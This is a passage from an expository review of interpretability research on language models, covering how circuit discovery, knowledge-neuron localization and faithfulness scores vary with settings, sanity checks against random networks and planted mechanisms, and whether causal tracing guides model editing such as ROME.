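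*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports similar clusters for the names task, using a method that traces signals between attention heads. Prompts that introduced the two names in a different order tended to have different circuits.

These results seem to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrase. One possible explanation is that each paraphrased dataset mixed several wordings. Averages over similar mixtures would give similar circuits, even if no single prompt used the averaged circuit.

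Wu and colleagues also examined models trained with most of their weights at zero, hoping that a smaller network would use one circuit for every template. The circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser. But in one comparison, overlap between the circuits for unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may have been using the same few components for everything.

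Wording has an even larger effect on the neurons that seem to store a fact. If the knowledge neuron thesis is right, a search should find the same few neurons for a fact however the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched separately for each wording of a fact. They then took all the neurons found for that fact and scored consistency as the share found with more than one wording.

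In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts fell below the consistency threshold with all three search methods tested. The proportion was 70% with a threshold calculated from the data. Even the facts above the first threshold had an average consistency of only 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the method.

They then erased facts by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. The table gives their results for the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B. Higher scores are better except in the last column, which shows how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text (perplexity).

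| Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

The neurons seem to matter for a particular wording of the question rather than for the fact itself, since erasing random neurons should not have affected one wording so much more than the others. Chen and colleagues propose that attention selects which neurons to use for each query. A developer who erased the neurons found with one wording of a dangerous fact would probably leave the fact available through other wordings, and erasing the neurons for every wording would do a lot of damage elsewhere.

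### A circuit's score also depends on the test

Faithfulness scores, which researchers could use to choose between circuits, also change with the settings. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the names task recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They replaced the heads outside the circuit with average values and treated each token position separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied these choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

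Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. Earlier studies had made all of these choices, and each of the seven that Miller and colleagues reviewed had used a different combination.

The measured share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers can even depend on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.5 and 0.5. Averaging before dividing gives about 98%, while dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives about 294%.

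- If we average first, the circuit recovers 4.0 / 4.1, or 98%.
- If we divide first, it recovers 87.5% on one prompt and 500% on the other, for an average of 294%.

On the real circuit, dividing first also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues take the spread as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

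Wu and colleagues find most of the extreme scores harmless. These scores come mainly from prompts where the full model's effect is close to zero, like the second prompt in the example. On such prompts, the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than usual. This finding weakens the argument from individual prompts, but it doesn't explain why the average score changes so much with the type of ablation.

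A toy model studied by Miller and colleagues shows one reason the result can depend on the type of ablation. The model runs a known program that calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its attention heads uses the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting the head's input to zero removes this information, so a search with zero ablation has to include the connection that carries it. Replacing the input with its value from another text leaves the positions intact, so the connection looks unnecessary. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether we count working out the positions as part of the task. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

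The same thing can happen in a trained model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B choose which of two cities was a country's capital, and selected 12 of the model's neurons. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either.

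The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The answer depends on this constant signal, which carries no information about which capital is correct. A researcher who used only zero ablation and a random control could easily have called these "capital neurons".

### When the analyst chooses differently

Méloux and colleagues also compared settings on the same data. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges. The circuits shared 3 of their 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so they were equally good by that measure.

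The versions differed in two settings. One took the median score across prompts and used replacement values from corrupted prompts, while the other summed the scores and used average replacement values. Changing only the replacement values gave a 16-edge circuit that was entirely inside the 28-edge one, so most of the disagreement came from using the median.

Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small by varying many choices at once, but the circuits together contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

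Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what such differences could mean for regulation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including a description of the system's general logic. If a provider based that description on a circuit, a second analyst with the same model and tools ought to reach a compatible conclusion.

Mahale tested this with GPT-2 small on the names task.

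1. List the choices an analyst has to make: the search objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the performance measure, the threshold, the prompt format and the random sample. Take every option from a published implementation.
2. Register the plan in advance, with 18,480 combinations of these options. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840.
3. Run each combination and apply a fixed rule to choose the size of the circuit. The rule found no acceptable circuit in 8,279 cases, which left 7,561.
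4. Use a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour lies (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed).
5. Count how often two combinations lead to different statements.

| Held fixed | Circuit size in the statement? | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 73.2% |
| Performance measure | Yes | 59.4% |
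| Nothing | No | 57.3% |
| Circuit size | No | 27.1% |

The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour is distributed and located in early layers. The next most common, with 28.5%, was that it is sparse and located in late layers. Two analysts could therefore give contradictory accounts of the same model while each using only settings with published precedents.

Much of the disagreement is about circuit size. The rule produced circuits with 10 to 10,000 edges. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000, which is nearly a third of the model. A regulator could remove much of the disagreement by specifying the circuit's size.

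That would help less with small circuits, the ones people usually want. With size held fixed, all circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which lowers the average share of pairs that differed. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, 34% to 58% of pairs still led to different statements about how widely the behaviour was spread.

Full statements from the discovered circuits differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random sets of edges of the same size, so the circuits were not arbitrary. This advantage held only up to 200 edges, because larger random sets touch nearly every component and so almost always lead to the same statement.

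The exact percentages depend heavily on the design. Mahale studied one small model and one task, and used a statement format of Mahale's own. The size rule discarded 78% of the combinations that measured performance by sufficiency but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, so combinations using comprehensiveness make up 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The design also weights every combination equally, though a careful analyst would probably reject some. The 73.2% figure therefore describes this collection of settings and can't be read as the chance that two experts would disagree.

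### Do different circuits do the same computation?

Low overlap would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable versions of one computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, an OR gate whose components A and B both copy the input. A circuit with only A reproduces the model perfectly, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

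An additional intervention can distinguish the candidate circuits. If the input is 0 and we set B to 1, the full model's output changes, but a circuit without B can't reproduce that change. Only the circuit with both components matches the model under all such interventions. In a search that tests only ordinary inputs, the choice between A and B would be more or less arbitrary.

The best evidence that this happens in language models comes from Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying a word from earlier in a random sequence, for example by completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and added a mixed condition. They extracted 75 circuits in total.

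Average overlap between bands ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Two searches within the same band overlapped only slightly more, by 0.013 to 0.032, so the imperfect overlap between bands is weak evidence that models handle rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits to the edges that all bands shared. These extra edges helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, which suggests that they did nothing special for rare words. Adding the same number of random edges gave only 1% to 3% of the boost. Activations were also interchangeable between bands.

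To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where direct ablations had confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, the circuits differed in both structure and function.

The copying circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Their tests also couldn't detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

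Circuits can overlap even less and still perform well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the names task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96. Each scored 100% when all edges outside it were set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither can be *the* mechanism for the task.

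It is less clear that the intact model uses both circuits. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the model got only 46.2% of prompts right, although it still contained all but 96 of the second circuit's edges. If those 96 shared edges are essential, the circuits are less independent than their overlap suggests. If they aren't, the second circuit must stop working when the model's other edges are active, and the search may have found edges that can do the task but normally don't.

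Yavuz found alternatives without searching for low overlap. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to Simba's enemy, the villain Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they had on the first step alone. This often changed the model's preferred answer to that of the first step, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar".

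Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. Inserting values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so some of these subsets may work by disrupting that answer rather than by supplying "Simba".

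Mahale argues that the circuits in the regulatory study were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. But Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance given the circuits' accuracy, was only 0.015.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because kappa depends on whether two circuits fail on the same prompts. Suppose two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right but fail on different ones. They agree on 90 prompts, and chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa is slightly negative. Yet both may carry out the same computation with different small gaps. The smallest circuits, by contrast, had an accuracy of about 51%, so many of them may not have carried out the task well enough for a comparison to mean much.

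The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the data and kept the method fixed, while Mahale changed the method, including the type of ablation and the size of the circuit. Circuits found with different data could therefore be interchangeable even if circuits found with different settings do different things. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to test circuits from different settings on the same prompts under the same ablation, and check whether the edges that differ can substitute for each other.

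### Keeping only the stable parts

If single searches are unreliable, a researcher can run many and keep the results that recur. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run the search many times, each time with different examples randomly deleted from the dataset. They include an edge if it appears in more than a chosen share of runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no decision.

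The method comes with a guarantee. At a chosen confidence level, the decisions to include or exclude an edge will stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the share of runs that must agree, and p is the chance of deleting each example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the guarantee covers one change. Covering five changes requires raising p to about 0.9, which leaves each search with about a tenth of the data. On the names and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues found circuits that had up to 80% fewer edges than the ordinary method's circuits and were at least as accurate.

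The guarantee covers small changes to the dataset, but not a new template or a different type of ablation. Voting can also remove edges that matter. If edges A and B are interchangeable and each search picks one of them at random, each appears in about half of the runs, so a strict vote excludes both from the final circuit.

In the copying circuits studied by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, but those that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest.

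## Would the method find something where there is nothing to find?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and flexible searches for an algorithm have all given positive results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The evidence for published circuits is stronger, since they reproduce the model's behaviour more faithfully than random circuits do. Researchers also test whether methods can find information that is there, by storing it in weights they chose beforehand. The best methods find 30% to 59% of those weights.

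### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, the researchers found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. They had tested many places separately without correcting for the number of tests.

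A check like this can only count against a method. If an analysis finds emotions in a dead fish, the same result in a living brain is not by itself evidence of emotions there. An analysis that finds nothing in the fish may still be wrong about the living brain for some other reason.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. One of the earliest concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier's answer supposedly depends on. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomized a classifier's weights and found that the maps could still look plausible. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects will look convincing regardless of what the classifier has learned.

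The paper also produces false positives of its own. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averages the activations over each sentence. In every layer, it then finds the principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) and correlates each one with whether the review was positive. Several of these correlations are significant at p < 0.05.

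With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to be significant at the 0.05 level. If we tested 600 components that had nothing to do with sentiment, about 30 would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 by the number of tests, which raises the required correlation to about 0.22. The paper says its correlations would probably not reach that threshold.

### What a random network passes on

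A probe trained on the same random BERT also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't help here, because the effect is real. A random network gives the word "dreadful" an arbitrary vector, but roughly the same one each time. Sentences containing the word are therefore shifted in a consistent direction, which a probe can learn even though the network itself was never trained.

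To find out what training added, *Dead Salmons* compares the model with random copies of itself.

1. Train a probe on the real model and record its accuracy.
2. Make B copies of the model with random weights, and train a new probe on each.
3. Compute p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 copies match the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 copies can give a significant result, because p is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the real model.

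| What the probe predicts | Model | Against guessing | Against 100 random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Better across layers | Only middle layers better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Much better, even from word vectors | Final layers clearly better |

For the coordinates, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, and only the layers after them were random. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, so most of what a probe reads from a middle layer could already have been in them. The random layers reduced the share explained to about 38% by the last layer.

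BERT may well compute something about sentiment that this test was too small to detect. At the usual 5% threshold, the sentiment result means only that at least 5 of the 100 random copies did as well as the real BERT. The gap between BERT and the copies widened in the later layers, and the probes had just 1,000 sentences.

### Four kinds of failure

*Dead Salmons* separates four problems that people often lump together as fragility.

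- Estimation error: the result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or comes from running many tests without a correction.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for single neurons and the model uses directions across many.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a probe can read a concept, and the researcher reports that the network computes it.

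Ordinary statistics deals with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks catch much of the mismatch between measurement and claim, but neither addresses non-identifiability. For example, in the OR gate with two interchangeable components, a circuit containing only one of them will beat every random network, whichever one it contains.

Non-identifiability can come from underspecification, where several explanations fit the observations equally well, as when two probe directions have the same accuracy. This mainly affects probes and sparse autoencoders, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer explanations, for example by using only simple probes.

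Several explanations can also fit the same results because of overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. This mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and self-repair is one symptom. More prompts of the same kind won't help. The researcher needs interventions for which the candidate explanations predict different results, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions those are. Dropping awkward interventions never makes the answer more definite, because every explanation that fitted before will still fit.

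### Interpretable features in random models

Researchers often judge the features of a sparse autoencoder by an automated interpretability score. A language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a description of it. The model is then given passages with some tokens marked, and uses the description to decide whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the feature. A feature scores well if these decisions are accurate.

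Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In the largest model, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding, cited in the paper, that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

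The team also ran the trained models on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores fell to about chance. So the random models needed consistent word vectors to score well. This is probably because a feature can stand for a single word, and a description like "active on the word *river*" is easy to write and check.

Heap and colleagues tested this by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose with depth. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise. The trained models therefore had more complex features in their later layers, but the interpretability score didn't reflect this. Entropy isn't a good score on its own either, since it was high for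 the noise.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact, froze part of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. The frozen part was either the encoder, which determines how active each feature is, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions. In a "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move a little during training. The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

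| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept, such as sentiment. To test causal editing, the researchers move feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Paris. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

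Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match the trained one. The probing results support this, since guessing scores 0.50 and frozen directions score only 0.03 below the fully trained version. With 73,728 directions to choose from, a few will line up with almost any concept. The editing results support the conclusion less well. The editing score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The fully trained version scores 0.22 above that baseline, compared with 0.05 for frozen directions.

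The soft-frozen version does match on editing, but its directions are hardly random. They must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, which still allows substantial learning. For example, a direction made of 0.8 parts random vector and 0.6 parts learned vector meets this constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with the learned vector, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

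Across the settings tested with repeated runs, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore helps, but a high score alone doesn't show how much, so the gain over a frozen version is more informative.

### Matching a random network to an algorithm

Makelov and colleagues showed that distributed alignment search can find a direction even in an MLP layer with random weights. Researchers often score such searches by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer a proposed algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied searches that aren't limited to directions.

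The researchers trained an invertible network to rewrite an activation as a list of values. To patch, they replaced some of these values with the corresponding ones from another prompt, then ran the invertible network backwards to convert the list back into an activation. The variable they were looking for was whether the names in a Mary and John sentence follow the pattern "A and B … A" or "A and B … B".

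The method reached 100% accuracy on test sentences in Pythia models with random weights. It also worked on trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which started to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task. The main assumptions are that every input produces a different activation in each layer, that each layer has some activation that can produce any given answer, and that the network solves the task. Because each prompt has its own activation, a flexible enough map can do the task itself by identifying the prompt, computing the algorithm's answer, and writing an activation that makes the later layers output that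 answer.

The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, and one attempt failed. On a simpler task, an algorithm that starts by copying its first input stayed at about 50% even with a flexible map. The researchers attribute this to the map's limited capacity. The experiments on random models also go beyond the proof, because those models don't solve the task.

Ordinary alignment search, which uses linear maps, is safer than this. Its accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own performance. But using linear maps means assuming that the model stores the variable linearly, and a search may fail only because the model stores it nonlinearly. Hewitt and Liang faced the same choice with probes. A more powerful probe finds more, but some of what it finds can come from the probe itself.

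### Testing circuits against random circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests and applied these tests to six circuits. Two come from compiled models, where software translates a short program into transformer weights, so the true mechanism is known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models: the names and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and two in small transformers, one for continuing repeated text (induction) and one for completing Python documentation.

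Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit.

| Test | Requirement | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often | Both compiled |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining score is unrelated to the full model's | Both compiled, induction |
| Minimality | Each edge matters more than edges from randomly added paths usually do | Both compiled, induction, documentation |

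Neither of the GPT-2 circuits passed any of the tests. The team could remove about 20% of the edges in the names circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure here, because a circuit passes when the test doesn't detect a violation, and a test on too few prompts is unlikely to detect one. The team didn't measure how often a flawed circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

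An easier test compares the circuit with 100 random ones, built by adding random paths from input to output. The circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 5% level, that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, and the two circuits from small transformers passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

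Damage from removal was less informative. Removing each of the four circuits did more harm than removing an equal number of edges from the rest of the model. But for both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the *whole* model's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did less harm than replacing only the circuit's, possibly because a full replacement gives the model's normal response to the corrupted prompt, while a partial one mixes two prompts. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit by.

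### Choosing the comparison

These controls are not interchangeable. The sentiment probe on BERT, for example, easily beats guessing and still fails against random weights.

| Comparison | Question it answers | What could still explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Are the activations related to the labels at all? | Information already present in the words |
| Random weights throughout | Does the result depend on training? | Training of the word vectors alone |
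| Trained word vectors, random layers | Do the layers add anything? | Information the model never uses |
| Partly trained model | Does the result appear when the ability does? | Something else learned at the same time |
| Random units, same number | Do these units matter more than others? | Unusually large activations |
| Random circuits, same size | Is this set of edges better than most? | One of several equally good circuits |

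A model with random weights is a useful control for methods that measure how well something fits, such as probes, autoencoders and alignment searches. It is little use for ablation, because it has no abilities for the ablation to remove. Ablations should instead be compared with ablations of random components in the same trained model. The localizers for arithmetic and theory of mind often failed that comparison.

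*Dead Salmons* also suggests rotating a layer's activations at random. Rotation mixes every unit with all the others but keeps the information. A linear probe can perform just as well afterwards if its weights are rotated to match, so this comparison is mainly useful for testing claims about individual units. Most of these checks take little compute. Rotating activations or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the language model, and often needs no more than one extra pass through it.

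### Planting something to find

Testing a method on random networks reveals false positives. To find out what the method misses, researchers need a model in which they already know which components produce the behaviour. A second localization method can't establish this, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made models memorize sentences using neurons they had selected, so they knew which neurons a method should find. They took 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked 1% of the MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. They then used five methods to identify the 1% of neurons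 responsible. The table gives the percentage of the randomly picked neurons that each method found.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, nearly on or off | 49.5 | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| Learned mask, graded | 48.1 | 19.3 | 39.9 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| Size of activation | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
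| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All five methods beat chance. The best two, which came from research on shrinking networks, learn which neurons the model can lose and still recite the sentence. They adjust all the neurons together, so they can account for neurons that substitute for each other. Zeroing one neuron at a time can't do this, and it did much worse. Exact patching also did much worse on the model in which Mueller and colleagues had trained a known circuit. Integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, found about one in eight of the right neurons in Pythia-6.9B.

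Each method selected as many neurons as the researchers had changed, so in GPT-2 small about half of the best method's selections were unchanged neurons. Some of these may not be mistakes, because a definition is written in ordinary English and the model needs many of its unchanged neurons to produce it. The test counts an unchanged neuron as wrong even if it helps produce the definition.

Chang and colleagues ran a second test on text that the models had memorized in normal training, where nobody knows the right neurons. They deleted the neurons that each method selected and checked what the model could no longer reproduce. In Pythia-6.9B, after deleting the 0.5% of neurons selected by the best method, the model could no longer reproduce 57.7% of the target text's tokens on average. The five methods ranked in the same order as in the artificial test, which is some reassurance that the artificial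 test measures something relevant. But the deletions also damaged other memorized texts, so the neurons weren't specific to the target.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information at a larger scale, in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They took 1,200 profiles of fictional people from an existing dataset, with details such as phone numbers, email addresses and driver's licences. They divided the profiles into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text updated every weight. They then tested unlearning methods, which try to delete information from a trained model. The methods suppressed the data in the models' answers but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed. The planted weights were scattered at random, so a method that works on whole neurons or layers could hardly have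 matched them. Information that a model learns normally may be less scattered.

Tests with planted mechanisms can also be too easy. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, and gave each of four autoencoder designs the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, one design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none, although those three explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the best design found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. On real activations from Gemma, the design that had done best showed no special advantage over partly random versions of itself.

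## Does locating a behaviour show where to change it?

Locating a behaviour doesn't by itself show where to change it. Researchers can often rewrite a fact, or make a model more truthful, by editing components that no localization method picked out. There is some evidence that a change lasts longer if it targets the components where the model looks up or stores the information, but few of the experiments behind this evidence separate the effect of choosing those components from the effects of the rest of the method.

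### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a study of factual recall, is the usual starting point. It introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of different words. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding noise to the word vectors of "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown" lowers the probability of "Seattle". The researcher then restores one clean activation at a time and measures how much of the probability returns.

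Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

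They tested this with a weight edit called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory. The layer's neuron activations for a subject are the key k, and the layer's output Wk is the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the key k\* for "Space Needle", searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes W so that

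new output for k = Wk + s(k) × (v\* − Wk\*)

where s(k) measures how similar k is to k\*. It equals 1 for k\* itself, so the layer now outputs v\* for the Space Needle. A subject with a similarity of 0 is unaffected, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 60% of the change. The similarity measure gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary text, which limits the side effects.

The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert into a model. The first two columns give the share of cases where the new answer outscored the true one. The last column gives the share where the true answer still scored higher for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

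| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject. Edits at layer 18, within the range that causal tracing had highlighted, carried over best to reworded prompts. The researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

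"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows only that the layer *can* store the fact, because an edit at layer 14 might have worked too.

### Edit success fact by fact

The average layer that tracing identifies can match the average best layer to edit, even if tracing doesn't help researchers choose where to edit any particular fact. Suppose most facts trace to layers 4 to 9, and layer 6 is the best place to edit every fact. The averages then agree, but a researcher who followed the trace for a fact that traced to layer 18 would edit the wrong layer.

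Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that tracing restored, and scored the ROME edit as

rewrite score = (probability of new answer after − before) / (1 − probability before)

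At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on facts that traced strongly to that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Regressions were also fitted to see what predicted the rewrite score.

| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
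| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are less striking than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation must come from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, where the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more variation unexplained, yet tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2%.

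The edits other than inserting a false answer made the task progressively more like causal tracing. One erased the true answer, another strengthened it, and a third trained the model to give the answer it had produced with noise added to the subject. The last, fact forcing, added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the true answer anyway.

Only fact forcing showed a clear relationship. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect explained about 3% more of the variation there, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. This makes sense, because fact forcing requires the edited weights to recover the answer from a damaged prompt, as the restored activation does in causal tracing. But fact forcing has little practical use, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

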